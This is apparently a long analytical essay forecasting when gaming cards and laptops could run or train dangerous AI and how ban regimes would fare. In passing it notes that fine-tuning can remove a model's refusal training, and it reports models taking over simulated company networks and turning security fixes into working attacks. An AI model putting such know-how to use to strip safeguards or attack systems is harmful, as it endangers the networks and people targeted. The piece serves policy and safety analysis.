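# When consumer hardware could run or train dangerous AI, and how early bans would have to come

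## Running, modifying and training AI on machines people own

Companies train the most capable AI systems in data centres, which hold many thousands of specialised processors. A government that wanted to restrict these systems could start by finding the buildings. It could not start that way with consumer hardware, meaning the phones, laptops, desktop computers and gaming graphics cards that individuals buy without a licence. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and chips keep improving, so a person might eventually run or even train a dangerous AI system on a machine from a shop. When might that happen, and how long beforehand would a ban have to pass to work? Running a system and training one have to be considered separately, because the hardware they require can differ by a factor of thousands.

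### Memory for running, arithmetic for training

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. A chatbot's model takes in text, predicts the next token (a fragment about the length of a short word), adds it to the text and repeats. *Training* is the computation that produces the numbers. It starts with random numbers, passes an enormous quantity of text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts every number slightly to improve the predictions. *Inference* is running the finished model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

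The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip, and the two are easy to confuse. Nearly all of the work in AI is multiplying large grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains that AI therefore runs on graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing games and which do many multiplications at the same time. AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 developed from those graphics chips, so anyone with a good gaming computer already owns a less powerful chip of the same kind as those in data centres.

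Running a model at a usable speed requires holding all its weights in fast memory beside the processor, because the processor reads them (or, in some models, a selected part of them) for every token it produces. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to 16 gigabytes but reduces quality somewhat. A machine with too little memory can leave some of the weights on its disk, but then it spends most of its time fetching them. Rounding has probably already achieved most of the memory savings it can. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks computing, common number formats have already gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, with little or no room left below that.

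Once the model fits in memory, the speed of its replies depends mostly on how fast the chip can read that memory. If producing each token requires reading all 16 gigabytes of a model, a card that reads 1.8 terabytes a second can produce at most about 110 tokens a second in a single conversation, which is faster than most people read.

Training is a different kind of burden. A standard rule of thumb puts the total at six FLOP for every parameter and every token of training text:

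training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that make the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. With tens of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, the total is enormous. Training also takes several times more memory than running does, but an owner can partly get around that by moving data between the graphics card and the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower. The chip still has to do all the arithmetic, so the remaining limits are its speed and how long the owner is willing to wait.

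### A phone, a laptop, a gaming card and an H100

The table compares four machines at the end of 2026.

| Machine | Price | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | from $1,199 | about 12 GB, shared with everything else on the phone | slowest of the four |
| Laptop | about $2,400 for a MacBook Pro | 6 GB on a small separate graphics chip; up to 128 GB, shared, in the dearest Apple models | perhaps 3 to 300 times slower than an H100 at AI arithmetic |
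| Top gaming card (RTX 5090) | about $6,600 to $8,000 | 32 GB | reads 1.8 TB per second; arithmetic probably within a factor of ten of an H100 |
| AI chip (H100) | about $26,000 in 2025 | 80 GB | reads 3.35 TB per second; 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits |

The memory sizes for the graphics chips come from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the gaming card's reading speed from *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and the H100's speeds from *GPU Architecture Deep Dive* (2026). The laptop row is the least precise, because laptops vary too much for any single figure to represent them well. Its price rests on a passing remark in SlashGear's *4 iPhone 18 Pro Upgrades That Are Bigger Than You Might Realize*, which describes the $2,400 top iPhone as costing "MacBook Pro money". An Apple laptop with 128 GB can hold a larger model than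 an H100 can, but will run it much more slowly.

Consumer graphics cards have become much more expensive since launch, which is unusual. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, less than a tenth of the price of an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that the cheapest ones at a large American retailer cost $6,599 in mid-November 2026. Around the start of December, TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* found a complete computer containing the card for a dollar less than the card alone. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so an H100 is now only three or four times as expensive as an RTX 5090. Card prices rose because memory makers have switched production lines to the more profitable memory used in data-centre AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices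 hit $2,000*. The same shortage added $100 to the price of the iPhone 18 Pro, as Engadget's *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro has an A20 Pro chip* noted.

Consumer machines have not gained much memory lately either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, Nvidia has reportedly shelved the planned refresh of its gaming range, and neither it nor its two rivals had new cards to launch in October 2026. The maximum memory in Apple's largest laptops has not changed since early 2024. The newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* attributes all of the recent improvement in what such laptops can do to better models and software. Forecasts that assume steady growth in home computers' memory therefore don't match the recent trend.

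### What counts as dangerous

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four criteria:

1. It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
2. It can substantially aid in developing a system that causes such harm.
3. Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
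4. Someone could modify it so that it aids that development.

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers a model that could do the work of a good AI research team, even if the model itself could not hurt anyone. The two criteria about modification also make the label depend on what people know how to do, so weights that look harmless at release might qualify two years later, once someone has found a better way to build on them. How much aid counts as "substantial" is still an open question, and Barnett concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system has reached that threshold.

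Much of the worry behind such definitions concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at practically everything. Narrower dangers can arise without it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes security analyses by AI companies that found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in real cyberattacks. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether such help would be catastrophic depends on how much of it there is and who gets it. But a model can be very good at finding security flaws in software while still far from superintelligent, so a date for "dangerous AI on a home computer" means little unless we know which danger its author meant.

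### Three milestones

Running a dangerous model at home is possible only if somebody else has already trained it and the weights have been deliberately released or stolen. The owner of the home machine then needs only enough memory. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a few. The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, roughly thirty times what an RTX 5090 holds, so people run smaller models on a single card. Epoch AI found that these smaller models were 6 to 12 months behind the best systems. A single card also limits how much reasoning a model can do. Current models do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so if the dangerous uses turn out to need a great deal of reasoning, a home copy might be less of a threat than the same weights in a data centre.

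*Modifying* a downloaded model means training it further. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen team released a model with 32 billion parameters that scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of the Qwen model trained on the output of its own, much larger system, which scored 62%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Nine days after that, a team from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions reached about 60% with its own version. The new versions were the same size as the original, so a card that could hold the original could hold them too. These teams trained on better hardware than a gaming card, but some methods freeze the downloaded weights and train only a small set of additional numbers, which brings the memory needed fairly close to what running the model takes.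 The same methods can remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

*Training from nothing* requires no one else's weights, and for that reason it would be the hardest to prevent. It is also much further away. Take a model of the same size, 32 billion parameters. Rounded to 4 bits it occupies half the memory of an RTX 5090, so people can run one today. Suppose its developer trained it on ten trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb that took

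6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An H100 running nonstop at its full rated speed, which no real training run achieves, would need about 61 years to train the model, and a gaming card would need longer. Better methods will reduce that time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. One H100 could therefore train an equally capable model in a single year after nearly four years of progress at the low end of that range, or about one year at the high end. This model already fits easily on the card, and a system dangerous enough to worry a government would presumably require a far larger training run.

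Running AI at home and training it there may not remain such distinct milestones. If a model can do AI research, just running it could speed up the search for training methods that need less computing power, so having such a model at home could bring home training closer.

### What a ban could cover

Laws could aim at four different things.

Most proposals start with large training runs and the data centres that host them. Barnett describes a regime that would prohibit training above a threshold in FLOP, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they leave the factory. Existing models would stay legal to run, since Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Such a law would keep people from running or modifying models above the threshold at home by preventing those models from being trained in the first place. It would do very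 little to stop people from training a model from scratch at home, because their gaming cards would be outside the monitored data centres and, once methods are efficient enough, their training runs would fall far below the threshold.

A ban on releasing weights also addresses running and modifying models, but not training them at home. It has to work every time. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk, training spreads copies across many chips, and according to Barnett nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A release ban would also let developers keep and use dangerous models themselves, so there would still be weights to steal.

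Limits on efficiency research are the main measure against training from scratch, because they aim to keep the amount of computing that training needs from falling. They would also delay the point at which consumer hardware could run dangerous AI, since much of the same research goes into making smaller models more capable. They are probably the hardest of the four measures to draft, let alone enforce, because they restrict knowledge, and the people who have it can move abroad.

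The remaining measure is to restrict consumer chips themselves. This would affect running, modifying and training AI, and it is the only one of the four measures that would still have an effect after dangerous weights had spread or training had become cheap. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that proposals usually leave it out. The burden on the public would depend on whether the law had to cover only high-end chips or less powerful ones too. Licensing a $7,000 graphics card would annoy gamers and some film editors, but licensing laptops would affect nearly everyone, and a legislature seems unlikely to try it. In Barnett's view, governing AI through its hardware would likely become infeasible once a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

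## How soon a home computer can run what the best systems did

The *running lag* is the time between an ability first appearing in the best models and a model with that ability running on one consumer machine. In between, a developer has to publish the weights of a model with that ability, whatever its size, and somebody has to get the ability into a model small enough for a gaming card or a laptop. Researchers have often measured the time until weights are published but rarely the full running lag, so most published lags are for open-weight models too large for any home computer.

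### The 2025 measurement

The main evidence on home computers is a study that Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson published at Epoch AI in August 2025. They first worked out which models a graphics card can hold. Its memory must fit the model's weights, which take about 0.54 bytes per parameter after rounding to 4 bits, plus roughly 2 gigabytes of overhead and a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. They estimated the cache at 6.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens of text. That leaves room for about 40 billion parameters on the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, and they set the limit for its 24-gigabyte predecessor, the RTX 4090, at 28 billion.

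They then took four measures of ability. For each, they fitted one line through the scores of the best models that fit on a card and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, then calculated how many months separated the two lines.

| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
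| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

In a typical pair from their data, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% the following July.

The three short lags are not fully independent, because the composite index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The only measure based on people's preferences gives the longest lag, although small models were also gaining on the frontier fastest there. Somala and Emberson warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B appears to be an example in their own data. In August 2025 it scored 61% on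 GPQA-Diamond, about the same as a DeepSeek model from January that was eight times its size, but it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, against 74% for the larger model.

The allowance of 8,000 tokens is also fairly small. Epoch AI says current reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the cache to 15 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Owners can recover some of that room by compressing the cache, rounding the weights further or moving some of them to ordinary memory, but this reduces speed or quality.

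### Newer figures

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes no repeat of the consumer study. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough update. In February 2026 Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, just small enough for an RTX 5090, and Epoch AI scored it at 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had brought the frontier to 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 11 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's record of the best scores.

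The 11-month estimate rests on one model, which is thin evidence. The model's score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, and the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, so the ends of that range correspond to lags of about 14 and 5 months. Another small model may have reached the same level earlier, which would shorten the lag. But Epoch AI scored the version that Alibaba hosts, and a copy rounded to 4 bits would probably do slightly worse, which would lengthen it. Still, 11 months is towards the upper end of the 2025 range.

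For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found an average lag behind closed models of four months, or 8 points on the index, between January and May 2026. The four-month figure uses a generous definition, which counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher score gives six months. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is around seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

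Other estimates also vary with the test:

- GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the result.
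- CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

Open models can appear much closer to the best systems on public tests than on private ones, and the difference is large enough to affect any forecast. On GPQA-Diamond, which is public, CAISI measured the open model GLM-5.2 at 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 93%. On a private test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

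Large open models lag about four months further behind on private tests. If the same is true of small models, the Qwen model's lag grows from 11 months to about 15. The increase might be larger for small models, given how readily developers tune them.

### Why small models catch up

*Distillation* means training one model on another's output. A large model's worked solutions include the steps as well as the answer, so a small model trained on them can learn reasoning that would be much harder to learn from ordinary text. DeepSeek retrained a Qwen model this way. Distillation requires only the larger model's answers, so its weights need not be public. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of harvesting the output of American models on a large scale to stay close to them in capability. The technique certainly works, but Anthropic is not a neutral source for the accusation, because it competes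 with those developers and favours tighter controls on them.

Developers have also become better at the later stages of training. SemiAnalysis reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all its gains come from further training. Such gains need no extra memory. Together, better training and distillation can quickly reduce the model size needed for a given level of performance. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 roughly matched its 32-billion-parameter model from January on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

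Lower precision and larger memories have also helped, but neither adds much now. Further rounding would help little, and the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 is only about 40% larger than the largest that fits on a 4090. If small models keep catching up at the recent pace, it will be almost entirely because of how developers train them.

### Cheaper answers on dearer machines

The falling price of running AI shows the same progress. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore priced whole benchmarks, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score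 fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. About a factor of 3 a year remained, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include distillation and better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates their split on GPQA-Diamond as about 1.3 times a year from hardware and 3.22 from algorithms, with a 90% interval for algorithms from 1.54 to 6.75. At the low end, algorithms alone would take over five years to cut the cost of an answer tenfold, and at the high end a little over one. These rates apply to running models, and the computation needed to train them falls at a separate rate.

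These prices are a poor forecast of what will fit on a consumer graphics card. Many large models now use only a selected part of their weights for each token, which makes them cheap to run in a data centre, but all the weights still have to sit in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models offered the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, so part of the fall in price comes from a design that helps much less on a card with 32 gigabytes. They also found that the price of running the newest frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models are bigger and reason for longer, so each new ability is expensive to run at first, including at home.

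The memory shortage has more than tripled the price of an RTX 5090 since its launch, which offsets about a year of algorithmic progress for anyone who still has to buy a card. Nvidia has reportedly shelved its next gaming cards, so the limit may stay at 32 gigabytes of memory for a while.

The shortage probably lengthens the running lag only a little. People who already own a suitable card lose nothing, and the extra memory in a whole new generation of cards added far less capability than a few months of better training. The shortage has more effect on how many people can afford to run the best small models. That could matter for common crimes such as fraud, where the damage depends on the number of offenders, but it gives little protection against one determined person with $7,000.

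### Two forecasts

At the AI Engineer World's Fair, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model in the class of GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. AI Engineer (2026) notes that Osman means a new, more efficient model and calls the estimate conservative. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the prediction implies a running lag of about two years. If GLM-5.2's weights take about a terabyte, as those of top open models generally do, memory needs would have to fall thirtyfold in 18 months, or about tenfold a year. Part of that reduction could come from rounding the weights. If memory needs fell only threefold a year, in line with the algorithmic part of the price trend, the same reduction would take about three years.

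In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Saagar Pateder forecasts that a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as an ordinary MacBook Air, will run a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5 by early 2029. Fable 5 was available by June 2026, so the forecast implies a lag of a little over two and a half years. Pateder expects the model to match Fable 5 on benchmarks by that date and in real work 6 to 12 months later, which would be mid-2029 at the earliest.

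Pateder assumes that large open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, the low end of what others have measured. Using CAISI's six to eight months instead would make the estimated date somewhat later. Pateder also assumes that laptops won't improve, and describes this as conservative. That would have been true before 2025, but the assumption is now close to accurate because memory is scarce and expensive.

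Both forecasts are much slower than Epoch AI's trend, in which a lag of 6 to 12 months would put a Fable 5-level model on an RTX 5090 between December 2026 and June 2027. Pateder's forecast is for a laptop that has half the card's memory and shares it with the operating system, which explains some of the difference. Osman's forecast of two years is for the same card, so the laptop's limits don't explain it. The poor results on private tests are a reason to lean towards the slower forecasts, at least for abilities that benchmarks measure badly. One to two and a half years seems a fair range for a top gaming card, and laptops would take longer.

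### A simulated break-in as a test case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

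AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that large open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. At that lag, their first success would come between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card would put the first success there between October 2026 and April 2027.

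The first open-weight success came sooner than that. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in mid-July, with its weights due for release by the end of the month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview. However, it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did worse still at writing exploits, programs that turn a known flaw into an attack. Tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never managed to run its own code, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

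The first success therefore came sooner than predicted, but reliable success may still come later than predicted. Which milestone matters depends on the target. An attacker who can try ten times without consequences needs only one success, and The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, nine failures would probably attract attention.

Later evidence on large models supports the same conclusion. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known flaws. But in October Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks and put the model 6 to 7 months behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 could still do real damage. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn published security fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox,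 at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

All of these models are large. None of the three open-weight models that AISI tested on The Last Ones, alone or with CAISI, would fit on a gaming card, so no official result directly tests the home prediction. Adding the time it takes to shrink a model gives a rough date. Consumer-sized models trail large open ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's index (11 months against 4), and seven months after Kimi K3 is February 2027. Using Osman's 18 months instead would give January 2028.

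The later part of that range looks more likely to me than the earlier part would suggest from benchmarks alone.

A break-in takes far more text than a quiz question. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and a model working through dozens of steps has to keep a record of commands and results that is much too long for an allowance of 8,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, a card would need more than ten days to write 100 million tokens, although much of an attempt is reading, which is faster.

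By then the best systems will be more capable. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that in December 2026 two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, a hardened AISI network with no deliberate way in, in every completed run. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI regards the lag before attackers have similar models without safeguards as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models. This helps organisations that do the work, but those with small, poorly defended networks of the kind The Last Ones imitates are the least likely to do it.

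### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write feasible laboratory protocols for recreating a virus with AI models than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Adding a lag of 6 to 12 months to the report's date would put similar help on a gaming card between June and December 2026.

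The available tests of open-weight models cannot confirm this, because they measure only whether a model will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but its benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covered 52 models and found that no open-weight model refused as many as half of the dangerous prompts. Refusals offer little protection on a home machine anyway, because the owner can retrain the model to stop refusing.

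Small models may also lag further behind in biology than in programming, because they have less room to store specialised facts. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the hacking results, so those results can't settle the question. That would take a trial comparing the protocols of novices who use a model that fits on one graphics card with those of novices who have only the internet.

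## How soon one home computer could train such a system

People already run capable models at home, so researchers can measure how far those models lag. Nobody has trained anything near the frontier on a home computer, so a date for that has to come from extrapolation. The simplest method takes the computing a system would need today, compares it with what one machine can do in a year, and works out how long the gap will take to close:

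years = ln(target FLOP ÷ FLOP one machine does in a year) ÷ (ln catch-up rate + ln yearly hardware gain)

The *catch-up rate* is the factor by which the training computation needed for a fixed ability falls each year. If this rate is 6 and home machines get 1.4 times faster each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 a year. The logarithms (ln) give the number of years until the run fits on the machine.

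### One card, one year

The top gaming card, the RTX 5090, is perhaps a fifth as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic of training, which makes it about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Assume that the owner gets 40% of this rated speed in practice. Over the 3.15×10⁷ seconds in a year, the card does

2×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 2.5×10²¹ FLOP.

That is enough to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It is also nearly three times the computation OpenAI used to train the largest version of GPT-2, its leading model of 2019, if the researcher Andrej Karpathy is right that this 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens. A home computer can therefore already train a model that would have been impressive seven years ago.

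The hardware gain is less certain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the price of renting a Google AI chip in 2019 with that of renting an H100 in 2024 and finds that the price per FLOP fell about 11-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. But it uses an H100 speed that is double the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. At the ordinary 16-bit speed, the price fell about 5.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year.

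Even a hardware gain of 1.4 times a year may be too high for home machines over the next few years, because the recent rise in card prices has lowered speed per dollar. Slower hardware progress would delay home training by less than one might expect. With no hardware gain at all, closing a 200,000-fold gap takes 11.1 years instead of 8.5 at a catch-up rate of 3, and 3.0 years instead of 2.8 at a rate of 60.

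### Nobody knows the target

The table gives the time from December 2026 until one card could do the whole training run in a year, assuming hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 each year. The rates of 3 and 60 are the ends of the range Barnett cites.

| Computing needed with today's methods | Catch-up rate of 3 | Catch-up rate of 6 | Catch-up rate of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁴ FLOP | 5.3 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
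| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.4 years | 5.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 8.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 5×10²⁸ FLOP | 11.7 years | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |

For a target of 5×10²⁶, which is 200,000 times what the card does in a year, the start dates are mid-2035, autumn 2032 and autumn 2029. The run takes a year, so the finished model would arrive a year after each date.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A target of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is more than five times what most of these models took. But nobody knows how much computing a catastrophically dangerous system would take. A model that finds security flaws might need less than the best current systems, and one that outperforms whole research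 teams might need much more.

Making the target 100 times larger adds 3.2 years at a catch-up rate of 3, 2.2 years at 6 and one year at 60. Replacing the card with a laptop adds about as much, because the laptop is about 75 times slower. That figure is based on Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with running a standard laptop for 30 million years. Even large errors in the target or the machine move the date by only a few years, less than the choice of catch-up rate does.

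The amount of computing developers use for training is also a loose guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than the weaker GPT-4.5 because the later stages of training had become a more efficient way to improve a model. The formula counts only the final run, but developers first do many experiments to find settings that work. An owner with one card and one attempt a year can't do that, so home training would depend on someone else publishing a reliable recipe.

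### Where 3, 6 and 60 come from

The rate of 3 comes from *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Researchers score it by *loss*, which measures how bad those predictions are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to 230 language models, relating loss to model size, training data and date. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Over nine years the gains multiplied to a factor of about 20,000. The transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, accounted for a sevenfold gain.

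This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it stops in 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training, which have since produced much of the improvement.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured ability instead of loss. It put about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale by giving each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. The paper then separated the gains from more computing from the gains from better methods, and found that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. That separation is the weak point, because the estimate of how much ability extra computing adds by itself relies on 12 models from Meta's Llama families, and the result is sensitive to those 12. A more direct calculation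 in the appendix gave a median of about tenfold a year, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

Barnett's upper figure of 60 comes from a similar direct calculation that used more models. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the least computation used to train a model that reached that level, and measures how quickly this minimum fell between March 2023 and September 2025. The minimum fell by a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year, depending on the level, with a weighted average of 57 and a median of 16. The analyst who did the calculation estimated the true rate at about 20, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

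Two Alibaba models show how fast the training computation needed for a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year.

Critics made several objections to the high figure. One was that it depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. That turned out to be mostly wrong: without those models the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to dismiss:

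- Developers tune newer models to benchmarks more heavily, so part of the apparent gain is in test-taking.
- Newer models reason at length before answering, so they need less training for a given score but more computing every time they run.
- The first model to reach a level is often wasteful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3's level about a week later with far less computing, and methods did not improve that much in a week.

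The analyst and the main critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic accepted that a rate of 3 is too low for catching up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, while the analyst forecast 20-fold. At a rate of 16, a 5×10²⁶ target would be reached in late 2030, just under four years away.

The lower estimates also agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is for pretraining, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third, from Gundlach and colleagues, is for running models, not training them.

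### Do savings from large runs reach small ones?

The formula assumes that the catch-up rate is the same at every scale, from a training run that fills a data centre to one that fits on a gaming card, but there is good evidence against this.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, over a range of training budgets. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a fairly easy loss target, 29 times as much for a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the largest budgets typical of 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while other changes, such as a better rule for adjusting the parameters, helped about equally at every size.

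*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found the same division. Adding three improvements that work at any scale to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.5. Improvements that need scale have delivered 10- to 50-fold gains, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to them. The experiments used only one small model, so the classification rests partly on which improvements developers chose to use in large models.

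DeepSeek's V3 is a useful example because export controls limited the company's access to chips. The final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most important efficiency gains work best at scale. Even this unusually efficient run would have taken 318 years on one of its chips.

This probably doesn't rule out home training. A year on a gaming card is a sizeable run by historical standards, with more than 100 times the 10¹⁹ FLOP at which one estimate already gives the transformer a 20- to 50-fold advantage. A future invention of similar importance might also save a lot of compute on a home machine. But savings that appear only above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP would not help a home machine, and the published catch-up rates include such savings.

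In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this distortion is small for AI companies. They probably measure progress every few months, comparing a new model with one that used perhaps a third as much computing, so little of the measured gain comes from the increase in computing. This argument is reasonable for the companies, but it does not apply to forecasts of home training, where the two runs differ in computing by a factor of 200,000.

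### The falling cost of GPT-2

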